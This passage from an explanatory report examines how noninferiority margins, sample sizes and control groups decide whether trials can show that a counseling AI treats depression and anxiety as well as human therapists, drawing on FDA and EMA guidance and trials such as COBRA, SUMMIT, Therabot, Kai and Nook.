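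To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose past trials show that therapy beats control by 3.0 PHQ-9 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 4.0. M1 is then 2.0, and if patients must keep at least half of that benefit, M2 is 1.0. Suppose a new trial shows that the AI is less than 1.0 point worse than therapists. Therapists are at least 2.0 points better than control, so the AI should be at least 1.0 point better than control.

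Using 2.0 rather than 3.0 is safer because an overestimate of M1 can let a useless product pass. If therapists were only 1.5 points better than control, an AI no better than control would trail them by 1.5 points, and a large enough trial with a margin of 2 would find it noninferior.

FDA followed these steps when it evaluated reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Pooled trials showed that the older drug streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. FDA decided that a new drug could lose at most half of the 2.1 points, so the reteplase trial had to rule out a death rate increase of 1.05 percentage points or more. The trial did so, and FDA approved reteplase.

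M1 comes from data, while M2 is a clinical judgment. FDA will sometimes accept a result that slightly exceeds M2, but rarely one that exceeds M1, because then nobody can be confident that the new treatment works at all. In the illustrative example, the interval from −0.8 to 1.6 includes M2 but not M1, so it would indicate that the AI has some effect without ruling out an unacceptable loss.

Cardiovascular trials usually require the new treatment to keep at least half of the control's effect, partly because requiring more would make the trials impractically large. Drug companies complained that the FDA's draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*. The final version did not redefine it.

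Advertising parity with therapists is a claim of equivalence, for which FDA expects a margin smaller than M2. FDA designed the noninferiority method to show that a new treatment works, and warns that a treatment can pass without being "even nearly as effective" as the established one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, makes a similar distinction between absolute efficacy (better than placebo) and relative efficacy (not much worse than the comparator). For relative efficacy, the agency does not accept a fraction of the past effect as sufficient justification for the margin. If therapy improved scores by 10 points, a margin that preserved half of that effect could still let patients lose 5 points, and the company would have to explain why that loss was acceptable.

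### How many patients a margin requires

The number of patients needed in each group is

n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / Δ²

where Δ is the margin and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. α is the risk of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin, and 1 − β is the power, or the chance of passing an AI that is truly equal to therapists. With a one-sided α of 0.025 and 90% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 1.28. If σ is 5.5, a margin of 2 needs about 159 people per group and a margin of 1 about 636.

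Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed because the formula divides by Δ². If a fifth of the patients drop out, the company has to recruit 199 per group for a margin of 2 or 795 for a margin of 1. The formula also assumes that the AI is exactly as good as therapists. If it is 0.3 points worse, a margin of 1 leaves 0.7 points between the true difference and the margin, and the number needed per group, before allowing for dropout, rises from 636 to about 1,300.

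Therapists' time makes a trial this large expensive. Twelve sessions for each of the 636 patients in therapy come to more than 7,600 hours. A company could reduce those hours by assigning more patients to the software, since 400 patients in therapy and about 1,550 using the software would give the same precision. But even with unlimited patients using the software, it would need at least 318 in therapy.

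The European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a margin just to make a trial affordable. If no feasible trial can exclude a clinically relevant loss, the agency wants investigators to acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard.

### What the older trials compared therapy with

M1, like the chatbot effect sizes discussed earlier, depends heavily on the control condition. Therapy's measured effect tends to be largest against a waiting list and smallest against a sham treatment. The effect against usual care, which may include antidepressants and support from a family doctor, tends to fall in between.

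The table shows three hypothetical sets of past trials. In all of them, therapy patients improve by 7 points, each confidence interval extends 1 point either way, and the margin must preserve half of M1. The last column uses the same σ, α and power as before.

| Control condition | Control patients improve by | Therapy's effect | M1 | Margin | Patients per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
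| Waiting list | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 208 |
| Usual care | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 636 |
| Sham treatment | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2,543 |

The therapists are equally good in every row, but the required trial is twelve times as large in the last row as in the first. A company therefore has a strong incentive to derive its margin from waiting-list trials. The resulting margin of 1.75 is larger than the M1 from sham trials, so an AI could meet it without evidence that it is better than a sham app.

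The appropriate row depends on the claim. FDA expects a sham or active control, so M1 from sham trials best fits an application for authorization. A payer deciding whether to cover the AI may care more about usual care, because that is what patients would otherwise get.

Published estimates vary in the same way. *Effect of non-pharmacological interventions on depression in obese individuals* is a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons among several treatments. A program based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) lowered PHQ-9 scores by 3.33 points more than the control condition, with an interval from 1.86 to 4.80. The lower bound would make M1 1.86 and the margin 0.93. The program lowered scores by 1.64 points more than exercise, but the interval, from −0.90 to 4.18, includes zero, so this comparison gives no usable M1. These figures come from people with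 obesity and may not hold for other patients.

Estimates also differ for a single kind of therapy. *A German climbing study on depression*, the protocol for a trial of climbing-based group therapy against group CBT, cites past effects for group CBT of 0.4, 0.68 and 1.3 standard deviations. Setting the margin at half of each effect would give 0.2, 0.34 and 0.65, which need roughly 530, 180 and 50 patients per group with the same α and power. The investigators planned to use the two smaller margins, which came from recent meta-analyses, because a large margin makes noninferiority easier to find. FDA's method would give even smaller margins because it starts from the lower end of the confidence interval rather than the average effect.

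### The constancy assumption

The method also requires that therapists have as large an effect in the new trial as in the old ones, which FDA calls the constancy assumption. Investigators cannot check it directly without a control group, so FDA asks them to compare the old and new trials, including the patients, the other treatments they receive, the amount of therapy and how the trials measure outcomes.

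The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. Trials repeatedly showed that they reduced deaths from heart failure, but other effective drugs have since come into standard use. It is unclear whether ACE inhibitors still save as many lives when patients also take those newer drugs.

Depression trials have similar problems. Suppose M1 came from trials of sixteen face-to-face sessions with moderately or severely depressed patients. A company then tests its AI against eight video sessions in people with milder depression, who have less room to improve. If therapy's effect is only 0.8 points under those conditions, an AI with no effect will trail therapists by 0.8 points. With a margin of 1.0, a large enough trial would find the AI noninferior. This can happen even if the company is only trying to save money on the therapy group, not to cheat.

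If investigators expect the effect to be smaller than in earlier trials, they can reduce M1. FDA wants specific reasons for such discounts, based where possible on data about the patients or treatments that differ. It advises against automatically halving M1 to account for uncertainty. This discount is separate from the choice of M2. For example, a cautious investigator might lower M1 from 2.0 to 1.5 and then require that half of that effect be preserved, for a margin of 0.75.

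FDA concludes that noninferiority trials of drugs for depression and anxiety may be uninformative. Even well-designed trials in these conditions often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, so nobody can assume that the comparator would have beaten placebo in a new trial. The European Medicines Agency advises against running a noninferiority trial without a placebo group where the trial's ability to detect differences (its assay sensitivity) is doubtful from the start. Both agencies are writing about medicines, but it would be rash to assume that talking therapy avoids the problem, especially if its largest effects come from waiting-list trials.

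### Margins based on changes patients notice

Some investigators start instead from the smallest change in score that patients notice or consider important. This appeals because a loss that nobody would notice seems harmless. Published values for the PHQ-9 range from 2.59 to 5.00 points, according to *Cost and outcome of behavioural activation versus cognitive behaviour therapy for depression* (Rhodes, Richards and colleagues, 2014), the protocol for a British trial called COBRA.

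The same protocol estimates that one of those therapies, behavioral activation, beats control conditions by 3.8 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.4. A margin of 5 would be larger than that effect, so an app with no therapeutic content could be about 3.8 points behind the therapists and still count as noninferior. Even 2.59, the lowest published value, is more than the 2.1 points that FDA's method would allow for M1.

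This can happen because the smallest noticeable change includes everything that changed for a patient between the start and end of treatment, while the therapy's effect includes only what therapy caused. In COBRA, average scores fell from about 17.5 to 8.4, or roughly nine points. If therapy was responsible for 3.8 of those points, the other five or so came from natural recovery, medication and everything else in the patients' lives. A worse therapist or a bad chatbot can reduce only the part of the improvement that comes from therapy.

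Averages can also hide large losses among a few patients. An average loss of 2 points could mean that one patient in five loses 10 points and the rest lose none.

FDA therefore does not allow M2 to exceed M1, even where clinicians consider a larger difference unimportant. The European agency expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller than the smallest important one, and the margin to be considerably smaller than the effect of the least effective treatment that clinicians still accept. So the smallest noticeable change can justify tightening a margin, but not raising it above M1.

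### Two trials of less specialized therapists

Two large trials have already tested whether workers with less training can deliver therapy as well as specialists, which is much the same question as the one about AI. The reasons for their margins were very different.

*Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Richards, Ekers and colleagues, 2016) reports the COBRA trial, which randomly assigned 440 adults in England with major depression to one of two treatments. Half received behavioral activation, which helps patients resume rewarding activities and avoid less, from junior mental health workers without professional training in therapy. The other half received CBT from accredited therapists. Twelve months later, both groups averaged 8.4 on the PHQ-9. At the worst end of the confidence interval, the junior workers' patients would be 1.3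 points worse, which is within the noninferiority margin of 1.9 points.

The investigators set the margin at 1.9 points, half of the 3.8-point average effect. If they had used half of the interval's lower end, 2.1, the margin would have been 1.05, and COBRA would have narrowly failed to show noninferiority. The 3.8-point estimate also came from trials of behavioral activation, but M1 should be the effect of the comparator, which was CBT. Earlier trials had found the two therapies about equally effective, so using behavioral activation trials may not have changed the estimate much. But doing so assumes part of what COBRA set out to test.

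Constancy is also doubtful. Many of the earlier trials were of limited quality, and they followed patients for only four months on average, whereas COBRA measured its main outcome at twelve months. When they joined COBRA, 78% of patients were taking antidepressants, and therapy may add less for people who are already taking an effective drug.

The investigators chose the strictest of the three margins they considered. A margin of 2.59, the lowest published value for an important change, would have required 120 patients per group. A margin of 2.10, the lower end of the effect's interval, would have required 180, and the chosen margin of 1.90 required 220. All three sample sizes allow for 20% dropout.

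COBRA also suggests that the sample sizes above may be too low. Its planners assumed a standard deviation of 5.4 points, but final scores had standard deviations of 7.0 and 7.5. With a standard deviation of 7.25, a margin of 1 would need about 1,100 patients per group instead of 636. Adjusting for patients' starting scores can recover some of the lost precision, though it recovered only a little in COBRA.

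Other researchers have since reused the margin. The protocol for the German climbing trial describes 1.9 as the "established" value for the PHQ-9, even though the trial's comparator is group CBT. FDA accepts a reused margin if the trials behind it are relevant to the new trial. The trials behind this margin studied a different therapy, so someone would need to argue that its effect carries over to group CBT.

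The second trial was SUMMIT, which Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025) describe in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*. They offered weekly behavioral activation to 1,230 pregnant or postpartum adults in the United States and Canada. Some saw mental health specialists, while others saw people with no specialized degree or previous experience in mental health care. The main outcome was the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, scored from 0 to 30, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

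The margin was 10% of the specialist group's average score. Three months after randomization, patients averaged 8.91 with specialists and 9.27 with nonspecialists, so the margin was 0.89. The nonspecialists met the noninferiority criterion because the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.86, which is 0.03 points below the margin.

The trial might not have shown noninferiority if the investigators had fixed the margin in points. *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, the trial's protocol, expected an average score of 7.93 and therefore a margin of 0.79. The upper bound of the main result exceeds 0.79, although an analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics would still have passed, with an upper bound of 0.77. The margin grew because patients were more depressed at the end of the trial than the planners expected. When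 the margin rises with the average score, worse results from specialists make it easier for others to match them.

A margin set as a percentage of the final score also has no fixed relation to the therapy's effect. The protocol's sample size calculation does not connect the 10% to the therapy's effect over control. SUMMIT had no untreated group because Singla and colleagues considered one inappropriate and arguably unethical, given the good evidence for behavioral activation. Participants who attended no sessions ended 2.05 points worse than those who attended at least one. They were not a randomized control group and may have differed in many other ways, so this gap may not be the therapy's true effect. If it were, the margin would be 43% of that effect, comparable to FDA's usual 50%.

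SUMMIT also compared telemedicine with in-person sessions. The investigators widened the margin for this comparison from 10% to 13% after the pandemic disrupted the trial. They disclosed the change and reported that telemedicine would have met the original margin too.

### The trial of Nook

A registered British trial applies this kind of comparison to Nook, an AI product made by PsyScale, which is paying for the trial. Nook delivers exercises and written conversation based on CBT and a related therapy, under ongoing supervision by clinicians. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluating the efficacy of an AI-delivered, neurosymbolic, human-supervised digital intervention for depression* (2026), describes a plan to recruit 400 people aged 16 to 64. Half will use Nook for six to ten weeks, and half will receive nine weeks of remote CBT from a qualified therapist.

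The main outcomes are scores on the PHQ-9 (or a version for adolescents) and the GAD-7 nine weeks after randomization. Neither this entry nor Tundra Space's *AI-Supported Therapy for Depression and Anxiety Compared With Standard CBT*, a copy of the American registration, states or justifies a margin for either questionnaire. ISRCTN lists no protocol or statistical analysis plan. PsyScale may well have set its margins in unpublished documents, but outsiders cannot verify from these entries that it did so before seeing results.

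By a rough calculation, a trial with 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 5.5 would have 90% power for a margin of about 1.8 PHQ-9 points, or 2.0 if a fifth drop out. With a margin of 1.0, it would have about a 44% chance of showing noninferiority, even if Nook were exactly as good as CBT and nobody dropped out. The planned analysis uses repeated measurements and may be more precise than this calculation assumes.

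The trial has two main outcomes, and its stated objective is to show noninferiority on symptoms of "depression and/or anxiety", which leaves unclear whether Nook must pass on both questionnaires or only one. If one is enough, Nook has two chances to pass. People can also enter the trial because of anxiety alone. Someone with serious anxiety and a PHQ-9 score of 4 has almost no depression for either treatment to relieve, and many such participants would make the two groups' PHQ-9 scores look alike. An M1 from trials of depressed patients would be too large for these participants.

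The trial excludes people with severe depression, a suicide attempt in the past year or a personality disorder, so even a convincing result would apply only to a fairly restricted group using a supervised product. Both registries listed the trial as not yet recruiting when last updated, in May and June 2026. PsyScale planned to enroll participants from June to September and finish in January 2027.

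### Whether wider access justifies a wider margin

Many people who want therapy cannot get it. If an AI is somewhat less effective but available to everyone, requiring a margin of 1 point may keep a useful treatment from people who have none. FDA's guidance gives this argument some support, because it allows a wider M2 if a treatment has fewer side effects or another important advantage, and is more flexible when the outcome is reversible.

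The European Medicines Agency is stricter. It accepts that regulators may tolerate a modest loss of efficacy after a trial has demonstrated an advantage, such as better safety or convenience. But it does not let investigators widen the margin by assuming an advantage in advance. It advises them to show that the treatment works, then show the advantage separately. A company that claims better access as its advantage should therefore have to measure it, for instance by counting how many people start and complete treatment who would otherwise have gone without.

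An AI that is less effective than a therapist can still add benefit by reaching people who would otherwise go untreated. In a hypothetical town with 100 depressed people, 20 see a therapist, and each improves by 3 points more than they would have untreated. Offering the other 80 an AI that improves each person's outcome by 1.5 points raises the town's total benefit from 60 to 180 points. If the payer then replaces the therapists with the AI as well, the total falls to 150.

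All of the gain came from people who had no therapist. To justify offering them the AI, the company only needs to show that it is better than what they would otherwise get, not that it is noninferior to therapists. The 20 people who lose their therapists gain no access in return. So the access argument is a good reason to release an AI that works, with honest claims about how well it works, but a poor reason to widen the margin behind a claim of parity. The margin still can't exceed M1, because wider access to an ineffective treatment doesn't help patients.

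The COBRA and SUMMIT teams both wanted to make therapy available to more people, and COBRA's investigators also expected behavioral activation to be cheaper, but neither team used access to justify a wider margin.

Wider margins also allow a greater total loss of effectiveness when each new product becomes the comparator for the next. Suppose therapists are 3 points better than control and the margin is always 1 point. The first AI could be 1 point worse than therapists, and each of the next two could be 1 point worse than the one before. The third would then be no better than control, even though all three had passed their trials.

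That sequence is the worst case and is unlikely, because a product that is worse by the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Products with smaller losses are much more likely to pass. In a trial with 636 people per group and a margin of 1 point, an AI that is truly half a point worse would pass about 37% of the time, and two such steps would lose a full point.

Successive noninferiority comparisons do not always lead to worse care. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan whose comparator was itself a program that did not rely on specialists. The margin allowed remission to be up to 10 percentage points less common with the new version, but it was 8.9 points more common, with a lower bound of 4.25. A trial is still needed to establish whether a given technology improves on a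 cheaper form of care.

This kind of decline is a practical concern under American device rules. If FDA authorizes a first counseling AI through the De Novo pathway, later makers may be able to seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with it. FDA could prevent the decline by requiring makers to test each new product against therapists or a sham control, rather than only against the previous AI. Successive updates to a single product can cause the same decline.

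### What data would settle the margin

Researchers first need a better estimate of M1. They could pool individual patients' PHQ-9 scores from published and unpublished trials of therapist-delivered treatment, and estimate its effect separately against waiting lists, usual care and sham treatments. They could then restrict the analysis to patients, courses of therapy and follow-up times that resemble those in the planned AI trial. If too few comparable trials exist, that would be a reason not to rely on a trial with only two groups.

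A trial that randomizes patients to the AI, therapists or a control would test the constancy assumption directly, because it would measure the therapists' effect under the same conditions as the AI's. The European agency considers such three-group trials scientifically ideal, and sometimes necessary where the comparator's effect varies a lot. It thinks withholding treatment may be justifiable for a limited period if it causes no lasting harm and patients can switch to an active treatment later. Withholding it for eight or twelve weeks might be acceptable for carefully monitored patients with mild or moderate depression, but probably not for anyone at high risk of suicide.

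The control group does not need to be as large as the other two. With 636 therapy patients, 200 control patients and a standard deviation of 5.5, investigators could estimate the therapists' effect to within about 0.9 points. They should still fix the margin beforehand. If therapists then turned out to be only 1 point better than control, a margin of 1 would clearly have been too generous.

Better data on M1 would not settle how much loss is acceptable, which is easier to discuss in recoveries than in PHQ-9 points. COBRA counted patients as recovered if they scored 9 or less on the PHQ-9, and about 66 in 100 did. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, with COBRA's average and spread, a loss of 1 point would mean about 5 fewer recoveries per 100 patients, and a loss of 1.9 points would mean about 10 fewer. COBRA's scores were probably less regular than that, but the estimate is close enough for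 planning.

Before choosing M2, investigators could show these figures to people seeking treatment and ask what loss they would accept. Some might accept 5 fewer recoveries per 100 to start this week rather than in three months, while others might refuse any loss if a therapist is available now. The European agency recommends consulting patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. For a counseling AI, the answers of people seeking treatment would be a better basis for the margin than the customary rule of preserving half of the standard treatment's effect.

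## What comparisons with human therapists have shown

Published trials do not yet show that a counseling AI treats patients as well as therapists do. Investigators have compared AI with waiting lists, the records of earlier therapy patients, large therapy groups, and trainee therapists who sent patients written feedback once a week. None of these trials randomly assigned some patients to a freely conversing AI and others to individual sessions with a qualified therapist. The Nook trial should come close to this design if it goes ahead as planned, though clinicians will supervise the AI.

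### Comparisons without randomized therapists

The trial behind the inference that Kabrel criticized included no therapists. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a generative chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to write for four weeks, and for another four they could write if they chose. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that all three kinds of symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

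According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, depression fell by an average of 51% among users who had it, and anxiety by 31% among those with generalized anxiety. Users spent about six hours with the software, which Jacobson equated to eight therapy sessions. He also compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers".

That comparison relies on other people's trials. Average depression scores fell by 52% in COBRA, the British therapy trial, but therapy may have caused less than half of that fall. The share that comes from natural recovery varies between groups of patients, so two treatments with quite different effects can produce the same percentage fall.

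The Therabot trial showed that eight weeks with a chatbot was better than waiting when staff checked the conversations and were ready to intervene. Heinz said no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In August 2026, VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* still cited this one trial as the evidence for Therabot.

The British company ieso, which provides typed CBT to NHS patients, compared people using software with therapy patients, though without randomizing anyone. Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, gave 299 adults with generalized anxiety up to nine weeks with a smartphone program. They then searched NHS records for patients who had typed with a therapist in real time, seen one face to face, or waited for treatment. They matched the groups on age, chronic illness,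 and starting anxiety and depression scores.

Matching doesn't reliably balance characteristics that weren't matched. People who volunteer to try an app may expect more from it than the average patient, and two-thirds of the volunteers had a university degree. Some imbalances probably worked against the program. Its users started with an average of 14.9 on a scale of difficulty with work and social life, compared with 10.8 for the typed-therapy patients.

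The margin was 1.8 GAD-7 points. In the table, a positive difference means that the program's users improved less than the therapy patients.

| Comparison | People in the program group | Difference in improvement | 95% confidence interval | Within the margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face-to-face CBT | 169 who used enough of the program | −1.0 | −1.9 to −0.1 | Yes |
| Typed CBT | 169 who used enough of the program | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 | Yes |
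| Face-to-face CBT | All 299 | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | Yes |
| Typed CBT | All 299 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | No |

Palmer and colleagues consider typed therapy the closer comparison, since both treatments consist mostly of written conversation. In the analysis of everyone who enrolled, the program did not meet the noninferiority margin against typed therapy. The confidence interval for the difference also lies entirely above zero, so the program was significantly worse. They describe this result as "approaching significance for noninferiority", which is too favorable a description.

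The program did less for depression. Among all 299 people, PHQ-9 scores fell by 1.6 points, not significantly more than the 1.0-point fall in the waiting group. Scores fell by 3.3 points among patients in typed therapy. This is unsurprising because the program targeted anxiety and excluded people with more than moderate depression. But anxious patients are often depressed too, and a therapist can respond to both.

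It is also doubtful whether the ieso program is a counseling AI in the sense used here. Accredited clinicians wrote its content, and the software mostly interpreted what users typed and selected a prepared reply, generating its own text only in specific places. A clinician assessed each person for about an hour before enrollment, research staff phoned every two weeks, and participants could ask to see a clinician at any point. Clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours in sessions with each participant, not counting the staff phone calls. The study suggests that largely scripted software with human support can relieve anxiety about as well as routine face-to-face CBT, but it provides little evidence about software that composes its own replies and runs without human support.

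### When the human treatment does not work

Most randomized trials comparing chatbots with human-led treatment have used a comparison other than individual therapy. An early trial compared the chatbot Woebot with clinician-led group CBT and reported that Woebot was noninferior for depression after four weeks. According to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, the report gave no significance test or effect size, so the basis for the claim is unclear.

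The largest comparison also used therapy groups. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested Kai, a chatbot used through ordinary messaging apps. They randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to twelve weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list. Kai's users ended 2.17 points better on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than the students in group therapy, with an interval from 1.67 to 2.67. Reichman University described this result in a press release, *Therapy at your fingertips*, as Kai outperforming human-led group therapy at reducing anxiety.

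But Kai also beat the waiting list on anxiety, by 2.15 points, so the results for group therapy and no treatment were within 0.02 points of each other. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) give the average scores for each group in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, a companion paper on 977 students from the same registered trial.

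| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The trial ran during prolonged security tensions in Israel, which may explain the rise. Kai may have protected students against this rise, which would be valuable but is different from treating an anxiety disorder.

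Without the waiting list, the trial would have lacked assay sensitivity on anxiety, meaning it could not have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Suppose Shoshani and colleagues had omitted the waiting list and tested a chatbot with no effect on anxiety. The chatbot would have finished about level with group therapy. With some 330 students per group, the interval would have extended about half a point either way, so the chatbot would have passed even with a noninferiority margin of 1 point. The investigators would have concluded that an ineffective chatbot was noninferior to psychologists, and they would have had no data to reveal the mistake.

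Comparison with the waiting list reveals this problem and also identifies depression as the outcome on which the comparison with human therapy is informative. Group therapy did work for depression, with participants ending 1.25 points better than those on the waiting list (interval 0.61 to 1.90). Kai participants ended 0.65 points better than those in group therapy (0.01 to 1.30). That difference missed the investigators' strict threshold for superiority, but noninferiority requires much less, and even the unfavorable end of the interval slightly favors Kai.

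This trial of Kai is probably the best randomized evidence so far that an AI can match a human-led treatment. But the human treatment was fairly limited, because each psychologist led about 20 students for 90 minutes, or about four and a half minutes per student. The average student had only mild symptoms, and the trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or severely ill. Three months later, when about a third of the students no longer answered the questionnaires, group therapy was no longer clearly better than waiting. Licensed clinicians also reviewed messages that Kai flagged as risky. Shoshani is the chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the product, according to the medical news site HCPLive.

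Kai's result on anxiety is also unusual. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026), a meta-analysis of chatbots that deliver CBT, found a pooled effect on anxiety of 0.03 standard deviations, or practically nothing, in eight trials with 1,161 people. The effect on depression was 0.40. Kai mixes CBT with several other approaches, so it may be better than those chatbots, but one trial in unusual circumstances is weak evidence of that.

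### The Kai trial as registered and as published

A trial's registration should fix its hypotheses and outcomes before the investigators see any data. ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the registry entry for the Kai trial, is dated May 12, 2025. The companion paper describes the trial as preregistered but gives April 10 as the start of data collection. The registry does not list the trial as prospectively registered. A month's delay in a twelve-week trial is unlikely to have let anyone see the final results before registration, but it weakens the guarantee that no one had seen any data.

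The registered hypothesis was that Kai's effectiveness would be "comparable to or exceed" that of therapy, but the registry entry states no margin for "comparable". The entry lists six main outcomes, and the abstract of the main article reports five. The abstract omits substance use, which the investigators had predicted Kai would reduce.

The researchers also planned a second experiment, in which students would use Kai, see a counselor for weekly individual sessions for three months, or wait. Individual counseling is much closer to what people mean by "as well as a therapist" than a group of 20 is. Neither the main article's abstract nor the companion paper reports results from this experiment. The first version of the ISRCTN entry set a target of 1,148 participants, without specifying how many were for each experiment, and the current version records 995. The second experiment may still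 be under way, or it may never have started. If its results exist, they would be more informative about parity than anything published so far.

### Testing the part that differs

A waiting list isn't always the right third group when comparing an AI with human therapists. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) published the newest direct comparison in October, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. They randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety disorder to one of six groups. Everyone in treatment worked through the same nine-week online course.

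The treatments differed in who wrote the feedback on participants' homework, which arrived about once a week. A therapist wrote it for some participants. For others, a language model drafted it and a psychologist checked it but never changed a message.

In one trial, people who received AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than those who received therapist feedback on a social anxiety scale with a maximum score of 68. The trial did not establish noninferiority because the confidence interval, which ran from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse, extended past the margin of 3.32 points. The investigators had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, which left a 50 to 60% chance of establishing noninferiority even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good.

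The course clearly worked, since treated participants ended 13.64 points better than those on the waiting list. But another group took the course without feedback and did about as well as the people who received it (0.96 points better, with a wide interval). If feedback adds little, AI and human feedback will produce similar results even if the AI's is worthless. A larger trial might then have passed without showing that either kind helped anyone. The group without feedback is the informative comparison because the AI and therapist conditions differed only in their feedback. Hlynsson and colleagues make the same point about their own result.

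Comparisons between AIs have this problem too. *Anna vs. Judith* (2026) randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to an AI-delivered CBT program, an AI-delivered psychodynamic program, or a waiting list. The two programs did not differ significantly. After four weeks, neither was significantly better than waiting, partly because people on the waiting list improved by half a standard deviation.

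### What the active ingredient might be

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked whether a chatbot needs to be designed as a therapist. They studied 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 used ChatMind, a generative chatbot built to deliver solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on goals and small next steps. Another 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither.

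Compared with no intervention, ChatMind lowered PHQ-9 scores by 2.67 points and ChatGPT by 2.47. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. All nine sessions were completed by 62% of ChatGPT users and 39% of ChatMind users.

The therapeutic method may contribute little, and the benefit may come from what the two chatbots share. Both give the user a reason to put a problem into words, and both answer patiently and at length. Users of either may also feel better because they expect to. Researchers have long debated a similar question about human psychotherapy, where quite different methods often produce similar results.

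The trial is too small to establish this. The interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.20 in ChatGPT's, so ChatMind's method could have added or subtracted nearly as much as the whole effect over no treatment. Many people also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 92 people completed the final survey, but its table of participants lists only 71 who did not drop out.

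Still, the result matters for the choice of control group. A company whose product beats a waiting list has not shown that its clinical design does anything, because ChatGPT might have done the same. If the company uses a general chatbot as its sham control, the control may itself work, which makes the trial harder to pass but more informative. And if general conversation explains most of the benefit in mildly distressed volunteers, matching therapists' results in that group would not carry over to patients who need a specific technique. Someone with panic disorder, for example, may need to practice facing the sensations they fear, and a sympathetic conversation could help them avoid that practice.

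### Which therapists, and how many

The phrase "as well as a therapist" is ambiguous because these trials have compared AI with different kinds of human providers. They have included routine NHS clinicians, psychologists leading large groups, and, in the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, ten students in their last semester of clinical training and three licensed psychologists. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with peer counselors in a small Chinese trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*.

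If a company claims without qualification that its AI matches human therapists, the natural comparison is with qualified therapists doing ordinary work. Experts would be a harder comparison, which seems fair if the company compares its product to gold-standard care, as Jacobson did. Supervised trainees are a reasonable choice where trainees provide much of the treatment, but then the company should advertise that its AI matches trainees. Trials can also make ordinary therapists better than usual. Kai's investigators supervised their psychologists weekly and used checklists to confirm that the psychologists delivered the planned content, which few clinics do.

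Bergman's licensing scheme sets the pass mark at the human median. Half of all licensed clinicians are below that median, and that does not make them legally negligent. Requiring software to match average therapists in a trial therefore sets a higher standard than the law sets for an individual clinician, at least for average benefit. The higher standard may be justified, because one piece of software could treat as many people as thousands of therapists do.

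Therapists also differ from one another, and this affects the statistics. Patients of the same therapist tend to have somewhat similar outcomes, so 20 patients of one therapist provide less information about therapists in general than 20 patients of 20 therapists. The usual correction is the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per therapist and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that depends on which therapist a patient has. Dividing the number of patients by D gives the effective sample size.

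In the earlier example, each group had 160 patients and the standard deviation was 5.5. If eight therapists treat 20 patients each and ρ is 0.05, D is 1.95, and the 160 therapy patients provide only as much information as 82 independent patients. The confidence interval then extends about 1.5 points in each direction instead of 1.2. If the AI's patients end 0.7 points worse, correcting for clustering by therapist moves the upper end of the interval from 1.9, inside a margin of 2, to about 2.2, outside it. With 40 therapists treating four patients each, the correction would widen the interval by only about 0.05 points in each direction.

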